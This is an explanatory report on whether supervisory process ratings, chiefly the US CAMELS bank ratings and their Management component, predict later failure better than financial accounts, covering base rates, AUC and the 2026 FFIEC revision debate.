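# Do ratings of management and process quality predict later failure in regulated firms?

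## What a process rating is and how to tell whether it predicts failure

A process rating is a score for how well a firm manages and controls itself, whereas an outcome measure records results, such as a bank's losses, a refinery's injuries or a hospital's deaths. Bank supervisors, nuclear regulators, hospital accreditors and commercial auditors all issue process ratings. The ratings rest on the idea that bad management comes before bad results, so a competent inspector can spot trouble while the accounts or accident log still look clean. If that idea is wrong, regulators are paying for information they would have got from the results anyway.

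The same question now applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence. An outsider can judge such a company by reviewing its safety policies, decision-making and controls (a governance review), or by running its AI models on tasks to measure what they can do or tend to do (model testing). Nobody can check governance reviews against the AI failures that people fear most, because those failures have not happened, but older industries have decades of scores and failures to compare.

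### Where the ratings come from

The largest body of evidence concerns scores from government examiners, who inspect a bank, read its loan files, question its managers and then assign its ratings. US supervisors have used one such system, now known as CAMELS, for banks, savings associations and credit unions since 1979. They supervise more than 8,500 of these institutions, according to *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

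Nuclear plants, refineries and offshore platforms have too few disasters to be graded on disasters alone. Regulators and operators often assess their safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how people in an organisation treat danger. Assessors interview staff, watch them at work and read incident reports. A questionnaire is cheaper, but it measures safety climate, which is what staff say about how their workplace treats safety. Safety climate can differ from safety culture because employees who are afraid of their manager may give falsely favourable answers.

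Certificates are another kind of process rating. An auditor compares a firm's procedures and records with a published standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management or ISO 45001 for health and safety at work, and grants or withholds a certificate. Hospital accreditation works similarly. The firm usually pays the auditor. A certificate is also a crude measure, because it has only two values and a firm that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

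Bank scores give researchers the most data. Examiners grade every bank on the same five-point scale every year or so, and each failed bank has a closing date, a combination few other industries offer.

### The CAMELS scale

CAMELS stands for Capital, Assets, Management, Earnings, Liquidity and Sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank an overall score on the same scale, called the composite rating. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common standards for US supervisors, adopted the system in November 1979 with five components. In 1996 it added the sixth, Sensitivity to market risk, and told examiners to pay more attention to how well managers control risk. Examiners tested the new version in 185 examinations before it took effect and found few differences from the old ratings. The 1996 version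 has been in place for thirty years, but the FFIEC (2026) finalised a revision on 4 December 2026 and recommended that its member agencies adopt it.

Examiners set the composite rating by judgement rather than by averaging the six components, and they may give some components more weight than others depending on the bank. The definitions in the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) amount to rough forecasts of failure, at least for the worst ratings.

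| Composite | Condition of the bank | Supervisors' response | Prospect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, minor weaknesses | No cause for concern | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, moderate weaknesses | Informal and limited | Not mentioned |
| 3 | Weaknesses from moderate to severe | More than normal supervision, possibly enforcement | Unlikely |
| 4 | Unsafe practices, problems that managers are not resolving | Formal enforcement in most cases | A distinct possibility |
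| 5 | Problems beyond management's ability or willingness to correct | Constant attention; the bank needs outside help at once | Highly probable |

None of these definitions gives a probability or a time limit. "Highly probable" could mean 60% or 95%, within a quarter or within five years. Anyone who wants to check the forecasts against what happened has to choose both.

The Management component is the part of CAMELS closest to a pure process rating. It is a score for the board, the executives and their control of risk. Examiners consider, among other things, how closely the board oversees the bank, whether internal reports are accurate, whether the audit programme is adequate, whether one person dominates decisions, and whether managers act on what auditors and supervisors have told them. One item on the list fits poorly with the others: "The overall performance of the institution and its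 risk profile." An examiner who follows it will mark down the managers of a bank that has lost money, which makes the Management score partly a copy of the outcome measures. The 1996 text also asks examiners to weigh management's ability to control risk when they score each of the other components. The FFIEC acknowledged the overlap at the time but denied that it was double counting. When banks and others complained that the ratings were subjective, it replied that nobody could eliminate judgement from them. Both answers are defensible for a supervisor, but they leave researchers with a problem, because a Management score that predicts failure may be doing so with information from the balance sheet.

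A bank's rating is secret. The agencies own the examination report and give it to the bank's directors and managers in confidence. People who leak a report, or receive a leaked one, may face criminal penalties, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Information on Application of the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (2019), a notice from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Directors did not routinely see the component scores until the FFIEC recommended in 1996 that the agencies disclose them. Some insurers later began to ask for a bank's rating before they would sell liability cover for its directors and officers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2005), which supervises national banks, joined the other agencies in reminding banks that the law forbids them to disclose it. Because economists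 outside the agencies can seldom obtain the scores, much of the research comes from people who work for or with the agencies that assigned them.

A poor rating brings closer supervision and makes it harder for a bank to expand. Supervisors normally examine a bank fully every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks that meet certain conditions, but a bank with a less than satisfactory rating can expect extra visits in between. It will also struggle to get approval for a merger, a new branch or a new line of business, because the agencies generally expect a bank to be in satisfactory condition before it expands. The composite and Management ratings both count towards a legal status called "well managed". According to the FFIEC's May 2026 proposal for the revision, this status can let a bank expand into certain activities without asking first.

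A poor rating can also raise the premium a bank pays the FDIC for deposit insurance. The FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) gives the basic range for established small banks since January 2023 as 5 to 32 cents a year per $100 of the base on which the FDIC charges, or $500,000 to $3.2 million on a base of $1 billion. (The FDIC proposed in June 2026 to lower the range, according to the Kansas City Fed.) A formula built on financial ratios sets each small bank's rate, but under the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) the composite rating limits the result: banks rated 1 or 2 have a maximum rate, and banks rated 3 or worse have a minimum. The effect of the supervisors' opinion was easier to see in the older schedule, which ran from 1996 to 2006. Among well-capitalised banks, those in the best supervisory group paid nothing and those in the worst paid 17 cents per $100.

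Bergin and Stiroh's *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* (2021) describes three ways that ratings influence banks. They communicate the supervisor's view, limit risk directly through the restrictions that come with a bad score, and give every bank a reason to avoid one. CAMELS ratings could therefore be useful even if they predicted failure poorly, but in that case people should stop reading them as predictions.

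### What counts as failure

A bank fails when the authority that licensed it closes it, and the FDIC usually takes over what is left. This definition is clearer than most in social science, but it leaves out troubled banks that healthier ones buy shortly before they would have been closed. Studies differ on whether to count these as failures.

At a nuclear or oil plant, failure means a major accident, such as an explosion, a large release of toxic material or damage to a reactor core. Commercial nuclear power has had three widely known accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which are too few for much statistical analysis. Researchers therefore study more common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, leaks and injuries that keep workers at home. These provide enough cases, but the habits that prevent sprained backs may have little to do with preventing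 explosions.

For certificates, accreditation and inspection grades, failure means harm to the people the firm serves or employs, such as when hospital patients die or catch infections, or customers buy a dangerous product. Such harm is common enough to count, but comparing firms fairly is difficult, because a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths however well its managers run it.

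Bank failures are rare as well, outside a crisis. *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 1980s banking crises, reports that only about 2% of US banks failed even in 1988, the worst year. So few banks failed in the years before 2006 that the FDIC could not model failure when it designed a new formula for pricing deposit insurance. Instead, as the FDIC (2016) later explained, it modelled the chance that a bank with a composite of 1 or 2 would drop to 3 or worse within a year. The formula's inputs included the CAMELS component ratings, so in effect it used examiners' opinions to predict their next opinions. That may be a sensible way to set a premium, but it doesn't test whether ratings predict failure, and any study that counts downgrades as failures has the same problem. Hundreds of banks failed in the crisis that began in 2008, and the 2016 rule estimates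 the probability of failure itself, over three years.

### Why a good rating can be wrong most of the time

When failure is rare, most of the firms an inspector flags can turn out to be sound, even if she flags few sound firms by mistake. In an invented example, 40 of 10,000 firms will fail in the coming year. The base rate, meaning the share of all firms that fail in a given period, is 0.4%. An inspector visits every firm and flags the ones that look badly run. She catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly flags 1% of the sound firms, about 100 of them. Her precision, the share of flagged firms that later fail, is 30 out of roughly 130, or 23%.

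Whether 23% is good depends on how she uses the list. If she picked 130 firms at random, she would expect about half a failure, so the failure rate on her list is nearly sixty times what chance would give. That makes the list very useful for deciding which firms to visit next, but a very poor basis for closing firms, because she would shut more than three sound firms for every one that was going to fail.

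Now suppose that only 4 firms in 10,000 will fail. With the same skill, the inspector catches 3 of them and wrongly flags about 100 others, so only about 3% of the firms she flags will fail. At the 2% failure rate of 1988, that share would be about 60%.

| | 200 in 10,000 fail | 40 in 10,000 fail | 4 in 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Failing firms she flags | 150 | 30 | 3 |
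| Sound firms she flags | about 98 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Precision | 60% | 23% | 3% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The last row gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen failing firm as riskier than a randomly chosen surviving one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here, only the failing firm is flagged in 0.75 × 0.99 = 74.25% of such pairs. In another 25.5%, both firms or neither are flagged, and these ties count as half, which adds 12.75%. The total is 87%, or an AUC of 0.87.

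The AUC stays the same as failures get rarer, so it is useful for comparing studies from different decades or industries. But it is easy to misread an AUC of 0.87 as meaning that the rating is right 87% of the time. In the right-hand column, 97% of the same rating's alarms are false. Simple accuracy is an even worse measure. In the middle column, an inspector who passes every firm without inspecting any is right about 99.6% of the time, while the skilled inspector is right 98.9% of the time.

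The rarity of failures also makes it hard to measure the inspector's skill. If she catches 30 failures out of 40, her true catch rate is probably between 59% and 87% (95% confidence interval). If she catches 3 out of 4, the interval runs from 19% to 99%. Even a careful study of an industry with four accidents in thirty years therefore cannot show whether its inspectors are skilled.

### How far ahead, and compared with what

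So far the inspector has been predicting failure one year ahead. More firms fail in five years than in one, so lengthening this horizon raises the base rate and helps precision. But the signs of trouble are fainter that far ahead, so she will catch a smaller share of the firms that fail.

The FDIC's chapter shows how faint early signs of failure can be. It covers all the banks that existed in 1982 and either survived to 1987 or failed in 1986 or 1987. In 1982, equity, the owners' cushion against losses, averaged 8.29% of assets at the banks that later failed and 8.84% at the survivors, both comfortable levels. By 1984 the averages were 6.85% and 8.64%, and just before the failures they were 1.54% and 8.54%, a gap that was obvious without a model. Profits, bad loans and a broader measure of the cushion followed much the same pattern, with a small gap in 1982 and a very large one just before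 the failures.

If outcome measures can identify only banks that are already in trouble, ratings of management might identify those that will be. But the same FDIC data show that banks' routine financial reports also gave some early warning, without an inspector's opinion of management. In 1982, four or five years before the failures, the banks that later failed had lent out 59.8% of their assets, compared with 49.6% for the survivors. A fair test must therefore compare management ratings with predictions from the accounts that include this lending ratio.

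The most important test of a rating is whether it helps predict failure beyond what outcome measures already predict. In the example of the 40 failing firms, suppose a clerk ranks all 10,000 firms on their latest accounts and flags the worst 130, which include 28 of the 40. If 27 of those 28 are also among the 30 failing firms that the inspector flagged, her visits have identified only three more. If only 20 are, she has identified ten that the clerk missed. Her precision and AUC are the same in both cases, but her ratings add much more information in the second. Researchers usually test for this by fitting a statistical model of failure to the outcome measures, adding the rating, and checking whether the forecasts improve, preferably for firms or years not used to fit the model.

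Bank supervisors have reasons to think that ratings of management and process quality predict later failure. The quarterly financial reports that banks file contain nothing about the quality of management, and only examiners open individual loan files. After two large banks failed in 1973 and 1974, the OCC set up a computerised system to monitor banks from a distance and examined them less often. The number of examinations fell from 5,426 in 1976 to 2,886 in 1977. Failures mounted in the early 1980s, and the FDIC concludes in its chapter that monitoring from a distance complements regular examinations but cannot replace them. The FDIC employs examiners and was looking back on a bad decade, and its conclusion does not rest on a controlled comparison. The chapter also cites studies that found examinations push banks to admit their loan losses promptly. This complicates any comparison, because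 a test of "outcome measures alone" relies on accounts that would have been less honest without examiners.

The test for any process rating is whether its score, set before any failure, separates the firms that later fail from those that do not, and whether it does so better than outcome measures alone.

A rating must be fixed before the event to count as a prediction, which rules out much of the evidence people cite. Investigators who arrive after an explosion are inclined to find a poor safety culture, and we can't know what they would have written a month earlier. An examiner who downgrades a bank after its loans have gone bad is describing a problem that has already appeared. Even when a study gets the timing right, its results are affected by supervisors acting on their own scores. If a bank gets a 4, replaces its managers and recovers, it appears in the data as a false alarm, although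 the examiner may have been right.

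## Three views of what process ratings are worth

Whether process ratings pass that test is an empirical question, but people often argue it from individual cases and first principles, and several of them have a stake in the answer. The dispute is most heated in US banking. In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed to narrow the Management component and to stop giving it special weight in the composite rating. Some former regulators and risk managers objected, while the lobby for the largest banks wanted to go further. Critics of auditing and of industrial safety have an older complaint that inspectors who review procedures learn little beyond the procedures themselves.

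### Bad management comes before bad results

The usual defence of process ratings is that weak management causes later losses. Banks lose money on loans that managers approved years earlier, under rules that a board set or failed to set, so an examiner who finds the rules weak knows about a risk that is not yet in the accounts. Clifford Rossi, in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, a June 2026 article, called weak risk governance a well-established early sign of serious trouble. Rossi is a University of Maryland professor and a former chief risk officer in Citigroup's consumer lending group, according to Starling Insights' *How US Bank Examination is Changing* (2026), a digest from the firm Starling Trust Sciences. He lists Citigroup and Washington Mutual among the lenders whose weak controls led to excessive risk-taking before 2008.

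Rossi's recent cases are Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank, which failed within days of each other in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. The FDIC's inspector general found severe deficiencies in risk management at Signature, whose managers were slow to respond to many of the examiners' criticisms. However, every bank on Rossi's list collapsed or nearly did, and he relies on what investigators concluded afterwards. He does not count the badly governed banks that came through 2008 unharmed.

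Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, is a better example because we know when it made the decision that hurt it. According to the FDIC's history of the 1980s crises, the bank acted on a report by the consultants McKinsey in 1976 and concentrated its lending on fast-growing parts of the economy. It also decentralised lending and made loans much easier to approve. It needed a federal rescue in 1984. An examiner who read the new approval rules in the late 1970s could have seen the danger long before the losses reached the accounts. The FDIC says quarterly reports miss this kind of practice, and it warns that important changes in a bank's operations may come four or five years before the crisis.

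But the same FDIC researchers also found evidence for the other side. They separated ratios that describe a bank's condition, such as capital and profit, from ratios that describe the risks it is taking. In 1982, the banks that would fail four or five years later earned 8.91% in interest and fees on their loans, compared with 6.97% at the survivors, probably because they lent to riskier borrowers and charged them more. They were also growing slightly faster, at 13.9% a year compared with 12.1%. These figures, like the share of assets lent out, come from the quarterly reports. The FDIC even thought that monitoring from a distance might be the better way to find risky banks, because examinations concentrate on a bank's present condition.

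Jeremy Kress, a business law professor at the University of Michigan, explains in *In Defense of M* why examiners first took an interest in managers. Before the 1930s, shareholders of a failed bank could lose more than they had invested, so they had good reason to watch its managers. Federal deposit insurance moved the risk to the government. Leo Crowley, then chairman of the FDIC, shifted examiners' attention from balance sheets, which recorded past decisions, to the people who would make the next ones. Kress takes this history from Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta's *Private Finance, Public Power*.

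He adds two cases in which examiners saw problems before the banks' financial statements showed them. OCC examiners counted Wells Fargo's sales culture against its Management rating in 2010, long before its fake accounts became a public scandal. Federal Reserve examiners criticised SVB's risk management from 2018 and cut its Management rating to less than satisfactory in mid-2022, but they rated its capital and liquidity satisfactory until the day it collapsed. Wells Fargo did not fail, however, and the examiners' warning did not prevent the scandal.

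If Rossi and Kress are right, Management scores should start to fall while profits and capital still look healthy. Among banks with similar accounts, those with poor Management scores should fail more often. The difference should be largest several years before failure, since the losses are plain to see by the last few quarters. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, implied something stronger in November 2025. He called the Management rating "the element that ties the others together", according to regreport.info's *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision* (2025). If so, a poor Management score should foreshadow declines in the other five ratings.

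### Score the results and the material risks

The case against the Management component comes mainly from the banks that are rated on it. The Bank Policy Institute is a research and lobbying group whose members each have more than $100 billion in US assets and would gain from a narrower rating. Sarah Flowers, one of its lawyers, told a House subcommittee that the Management score isn't based on any empirical standard (*Testimony of Sarah Flowers*, 2025). She said examiners use it to mark banks down for their tax compliance, their controls on money laundering or the reputation of their business lines, and can also mark down a bank that refuses to do as they ask. A bank can lose valuable legal privileges if it scores worse than 2 on Management, even if it has a 2 on everything else.

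Flowers cited a working paper by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues. *Noisy Experts?* (2024) found that a bank's ratings depended partly on who examined it, and that examiners gave their opinion of management about half the weight in the composite rating. She acknowledged in a footnote that it also found some predictive value in examiners' soft information, and that moderate limits on their discretion could make ratings more informative. Those footnoted findings are a better argument for tightening the Management score than for abolishing it. Flowers preferred to abolish it or, failing that, to replace it with a score for material operational risks, such as persistent failures of critical systems.

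The institute also calls the score redundant. Its president, Greg Baer, and chief economist, Bill Nelson, argued that every other component already takes management into account, according to Starling Insights' *Should We Redefine the "M" in CAMELS?* (2025). Flowers told the subcommittee that bad management will show up in measurable ways elsewhere in the examination, according to American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*. In the same article, Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former Federal Reserve governor, defended the existing approach, and others said it can be too late by the time bad management affects the balance sheet.

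In a short explainer, the Bank Policy Institute says both that the other components already assess management quality and that the Management score has become divorced from them. These complaints seem to conflict, because a score that merely repeated the others would not diverge from them. Both could still be true of different banks, if some examiners copy the financial scores and others penalise untidy procedures at sound banks. Either way, the institute should expect that adding the Management score to the other five would not improve forecasts of failure.

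Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, takes a milder position. In a statement the OCC released with the May proposal, he complained that the revision did too little about "double counting" in the Management component. Each component, he said, must provide "distinct, incremental value", and no single one should ordinarily drive the composite rating. This is close to asking for added information, but Gould wants a Management score that stands alone, which assumes that examiners will still have something to score after they take out the financial weaknesses. If he is right, the existing score should add little, and a score without the double counting should add more. Nobody can test the new score until examiners have used it for some years.

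Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FFIEC and led the revision. In a February 2025 speech she called it an "odd mismatch" that two-thirds of large banks had a less than satisfactory rating in at least one area, even though the Fed said that most of them had enough capital and liquidity. The arithmetic supports her point. If examiners flag two-thirds of all banks, the flagged banks fail at only one and a half times the average rate, even if they include every future failure. Used as a yes-or-no alarm, such a rating has an AUC of about 0.67 at best.

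However, Rossi would also expect weak governance alongside strong capital at a bank in the early stages of decline. One year's ratings cannot show whether his reading or Bowman's is right. Testing the two readings requires following the mismatched banks for several years and comparing them with banks that had similar accounts but better Management scores.

Bowman's other evidence comes from Matters Requiring Attention, which are formal criticisms that a bank has to fix. After a review of outstanding ones, she reported in a June 2026 speech posted by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements) that many were about gaps in procedure or documentation rather than threats to a bank's safety. In others, examiners had applied the practices of the largest banks to institutions with very different businesses. She thinks this distracts supervisors. She has also argued, as Starling Insights reported,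 that the Fed's earlier approach led both examiners and SVB to "overlook or downplay" the interest-rate and liquidity risks that caused the bank's collapse.

Kress and Bowman both describe SVB, and their accounts are compatible. The bank's Management score gave some warning and its liquidity score gave none, so the process rating did better than the rating of results and risks. Examiners might also have noticed the liquidity problem if they had spent less time on governance. We can't tell from the ratings, because the answer depends on how examiners divided their hours.

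Under the May proposal, an examiner could give a Management score of 3 or worse only where a bank's risk management practices resulted in material financial risk. According to Morgan Lewis, some commenters objected that this could replace forward-looking judgement with a lagging indicator. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Letter to FFIEC CAMELS Proposal* (2026), senators wrote that risks need to be addressed before they fester. The objection is only partly right, since a risk can be material before it causes any losses. SVB was badly exposed to rising interest rates while still reporting good profits. Phillip Basil of Better Markets, an advocacy group that favours stricter financial regulation, raised a harder problem. A rigid standard for material risk would require regulators to say how much risk is acceptable, which he thinks would amount to the government telling banks how to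 manage their risks.

The FFIEC reviewed the academic literature and found that CAMELS ratings contain important information that is not readily apparent from balance sheets, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. This finding covers the ratings as a whole, so it leaves open how much of that information comes from the Management component.

### Paperwork and false comfort

Rossi and Gould disagree about the existing Management score, but both assume that a good examiner can learn something useful from how a firm controls itself. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, was more doubtful. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described an "audit explosion" in Britain, as checks modelled on the financial audit spread to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management.

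Power argued that because inspecting work directly is expensive and requires knowledge of the trade, auditors tend to check the system by which an organisation checks itself. He called this the control of control. A system is easy to check only if it leaves records, so the organisation produces them. The records may then stop reflecting the work, with staff keeping them up for the auditor's benefit, or staff may begin to do the work in whatever way makes the records look good. In either case the auditor can issue a clean report, which reassures outsiders.

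He also thought that auditing was unusually likely to survive its own failures. Auditors can take some of the credit when an organisation they audit does well, and when one collapses, the public tends to demand more and tougher audits, while few people ask whether audits work. Power's book relies on history and examples, mostly British, and does not compare audit results with later failures.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, came to similar conclusions by studying industrial disasters. *Lessons from Longford* (2000) describes the 1998 explosion that killed two workers at an Esso gas plant in Victoria, months after the company's own assessors had reported favourably on its safety management system. Hopkins argued that audits tend to give managers good news, which they are glad to hear. Auditors confirm that a procedure exists and that someone has signed the forms, but nobody finds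 out whether the operators understand the danger the procedure is meant to prevent. He thought executives should be suspicious of an audit that finds nothing wrong.

Hopkins was just as critical of outcome measures. A plant can reduce its falls and sprained backs year after year while poor training or neglected equipment makes an explosion more likely, and the falling injury rate reassures managers just as a clean audit does. He agreed with Rossi that bad management causes disasters, but he doubted that a routine audit would detect it.

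Some critics say the same of bank ratings. Inspectors general report on every bank failure that costs the insurance fund heavily, and they include the bank's recent ratings. American Banker's *It's Time to Kill CAMELS*, an opinion piece published after well over 100 such reports had appeared within a few years, concluded that examiners had almost without exception given the failed banks good to excellent ratings until shortly before the end. Signature Bank also had a satisfactory Management rating for years, according to Starling Insights, although the FDIC later named management failures as the central cause of its collapse. But these reports cover only failed banks, so they leave out the ratings of the survivors. A failed bank's 2 gave some warning only if most sound banks had a 1 at the time, and it was misleading if most of them had a 3.

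Bank lobbyists use similar language. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the revision because it focused on material risks rather than policies, procedures and paperwork, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). But Power's argument supports them less than they might like, because it applies to anything a firm prepares for an inspector to read, including a bank's own accounts.

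If Power and Hopkins are right, a good process rating should be only weak evidence of whether a firm will fail. Firms that fail should have had ratings about as good as other firms' ratings, and most of inspectors' criticisms should concern documents. Ratings should be least informative where firms have the most practice preparing for inspections.

### Better measurement

Stephen Scott accepts much of this criticism but thinks the fault lies in how examiners measure management. In 2025, his *When it comes to CAMELS, 'M' should stand for 'modernization'* gave cautious support to a House bill that would make the FFIEC set objective standards for each component and either reform the Management score or drop it. Scott wrote that dropping it would be a mistake because management quality is an early sign of strength or fragility. His example was Credit Suisse, which nearly collapsed in 2023 after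 a loss of confidence in its management rather than a shortage of capital.

*In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) proposes that examiners keep some judgement but base it on a common body of evidence, collected with data tools. It asks regulators to develop evidence protocols, analytical frameworks and sample metrics with the people affected. It also reports that HSBC used artificial intelligence and behavioural science to find where risk management was breaking down and where its control functions were not working together.

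Scott has a commercial interest in this answer. He is the founder and chief executive of Starling Trust Sciences (Scott 2025, *Supervisors on Supervision*, title page). The firm develops software that analyses behaviour inside companies, and it sells memberships to Starling Insights, its research service on culture and conduct risk. Regulators who followed his advice would create demand for both. Bowman also commissioned the firm's study of the SVB failure. In September 2026 she said that the early results supported her call for new reporting practices among Fed supervisors (Campbell 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Scott could still be right, but his article gives no figures to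 show that HSBC's indicators moved before any losses did.

Rossi also wants better measurement. He would add a separate risk management score, R, and use it in pricing deposit insurance. The score would be based on the number and severity of supervisory criticisms, the qualifications of directors on the risk committee, turnover among senior risk staff, and spending on risk management. Karen Petrou, a banking consultant, told American Banker that examiners could compare executive pay and board composition with benchmarks. She would rather drop the Management score than keep it unrefined.

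Most of these figures would be easy to collect, but a count of supervisory criticisms restates the examiners' opinion as a number. If Bowman is right that many of those criticisms concern documentation, the count would have the same problem. And a bank that knows which figures are on the list can appoint well-qualified directors to its risk committee and then ignore them, as Power would expect.

### Where the views part

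Much of the disagreement is about how early ratings can signal failure. Nobody doubts that a bank rated 5 is in trouble. Rossi's claim depends on Management scores falling while a supervisor still has time to act, and a downgrade a few months before failure is of limited use. SVB's came less than a year before it failed. The critic who wanted to abolish CAMELS looked at ratings close to failure, while Rossi's claim concerns the years before that, so a fair comparison has to state the time horizon for each result.

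The Bank Policy Institute and Rossi disagree about whether the Management score adds information. The most useful evidence would come from banks with a poor Management score and good scores on everything else. Outsiders rarely see these cases because regulators release a bank's ratings only after it has failed. The public record therefore includes banks that failed after a poor Management score and banks that failed without one, but hardly any that received a poor score and survived. Researchers with access to the agencies' files can count all three groups.

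Even a clear result for banks might not apply to industrial accidents. A bank's troubles usually build up in its quarterly figures, so Bowman has something to rate instead of procedures. A refinery may have no bad results until it explodes, and Hopkins's point about injury rates suggests that the results it does have can mislead. Regulators of such plants have less other evidence to rely on if process ratings turn out to measure only paperwork.

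Using a rating may also make it less informative. When a poor score can block a merger, managers have reason to give examiners what they ask for, whether or not it makes the bank safer. The Bank Policy Institute says that examiners punish banks that refuse. Rossi treats slow responses to examiners as a warning sign, and he objected when the FFIEC proposed to remove responsiveness from what examiners consider. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether a bank with a low score is independent or badly run. What happens to such banks later would help to show who is right, unless the low score itself made the managers change course. Certificates are subject to a different pressure, because the firm usually hires the auditor who decides whether it passes.

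## How early bank ratings signal failure

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential ratings held by the Federal Reserve to measure how well the composite rating predicts failure over several time horizons. The data cover more than 200,000 examinations of around 10,000 US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. About 550 of those banks failed.

For every quarter, the study took each bank's latest rating and public accounts and recorded whether the bank failed within the next year, in the second or third year, or in the fourth or fifth. A weak bank that found a buyer before the authorities closed it counts as a survivor. Most of the failures came during or after the crisis that began in 2008, so the study largely tests how well ratings predicted failure in one property bust.

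### The last year before failure

Examiners rarely miss a bank that is about to fail. The table shows how often banks had each composite rating, quarter by quarter.

| Composite | Surviving banks | Banks within five years of failure | Banks within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

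In the last year before failure, only 7% of the ratings were still 1 or 2. Correia and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, which had a 2, as one of these rare cases.

A strict cut-off on the ratings flags about 75% of the banks that will fail within a year and less than 1% of the others. That is about as accurate as the invented inspector who caught 30 of 40 failing firms and wrongly flagged 1% of the sound ones. A looser cut-off flags close to 90% of the failing banks and about 5% of the others. In the average quarter, only 0.29% of banks were within a year of failing, so about a fifth of the banks flagged at the strict cut-off would fail, and about a twentieth of those flagged at the looser one.

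The FFIEC describes failure as "highly probable" for a bank with a composite rating of 5, and in these results about 30% of such banks failed within three years. Failure is "a distinct possibility" for a bank with a 4, and 6% of those banks failed. The figure for banks with a 1 or 2 was close to zero. Some banks with a 5 survived by finding a buyer, so their ratings count as false alarms. *Why Do Some Troubled Banks Fail Instead of Merge?* (2024), which compares over 4,000 merged banks with 466 failed ones, reports that the FDIC encourages managers of troubled banks to look for a buyer and that most troubled banks do not fail, even in a crisis.

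The risk of failure rises much more from one grade to the next at the weak end of the scale. Compared with a bank rated 1, a bank rated 3 was 0.2 percentage points more likely to fail in the next year, a bank rated 4 was 2 points more likely, and a bank rated 5 was 19 points more likely. *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model of Bank Failures* (Wheelock and Wilson, 1999) also found, in earlier data, that a downgrade raised the risk of failure more at a bank whose rating was already weak.

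Part of this accuracy arises because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes, and depositors seldom force a closure by withdrawing their money. Supervisors have often given the bank a 5 on the same evidence that leads them to close it. Failure depends on their judgement as well as the bank's condition, since banks that happened to draw stricter examiners early in the 2008 crisis were more likely to fail. The final ratings were also usually recent. The average gap between examinations was 415 days for all banks but 177 days for banks in their last year.

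A rating also has to predict failure better than a forecast based on the bank's accounts. Correia and colleagues built such a forecast from three measures: net income relative to assets, as a sign of solvency; the share of deposits locked in for a fixed term, which cost a bank more than ordinary deposits; and loan growth over the previous three years. For failure within a year, the ratings had an AUC of 0.96 and the forecast from the accounts had an AUC of 0.94.

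This small gap is unsurprising because accounting data were good predictors of bank failure long before CAMELS existed. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) tracked about 37,000 US banks from 1863 onward. Forecasts based on simple accounting ratios had an AUC for failure within a year of 0.86 before federal deposit insurance and between 0.90 and 0.95 in the modern period. Banks in the worst 5% for both solvency and funding had a more than 25% chance of failing within three years, close to the 30% for banks with a composite rating of 5.

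When failure is near, however, the rating does add information to the accounts, though the AUC doesn't show it. Suppose a supervisor ranks all banks by predicted risk and flags the riskiest until she has caught a tenth of those that will fail within the year. If she ranks them by rating alone, 28% of the banks she flags will fail. If she uses the accounts alone, 30% will, and if she uses both, 50% will, even though the combined forecast has no higher an AUC than the ratings alone.

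The AUC depends on how all banks are ranked, most of which are safe and easy to place, while the supervisor's list depends only on how the worst banks are ranked. The accounts can be used to rank banks that share a rating of 5, which probably explains much of the gain.

### Two to five years ahead

The ratings lose their advantage at longer horizons. The table gives each forecast's AUC for years outside the data used to fit it.

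| Forecast based on | Fails within one year | Fails in year two or three | Fails in year four or five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite rating | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Solvency and funding | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Loan growth | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| All three accounting measures | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Rating and accounting measures | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

All of these forecasts, including the rating-based one, also use the bank's age. Failing banks are 22 years old on average, compared with 37 for all banks, so the rating alone might predict failure slightly less well than the first row suggests.

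The combined forecast beats both of the others at the longer horizons, but the rating contributes little to it. Adding the rating to the accounts raises the AUC from 0.83 to 0.86 for years two and three, and from 0.78 to 0.79 for years four and five. It raises the share of banks on the supervisor's short list that will fail from 11.5% to 12.5% for years two and three, and from 2.2% to 2.4% for years four and five. The rating therefore adds most in the last year before failure, when trouble is already plain, whereas Rossi's argument implies that it should add most several years earlier. However, his claim is about the Management score, which the composite combines with five others.

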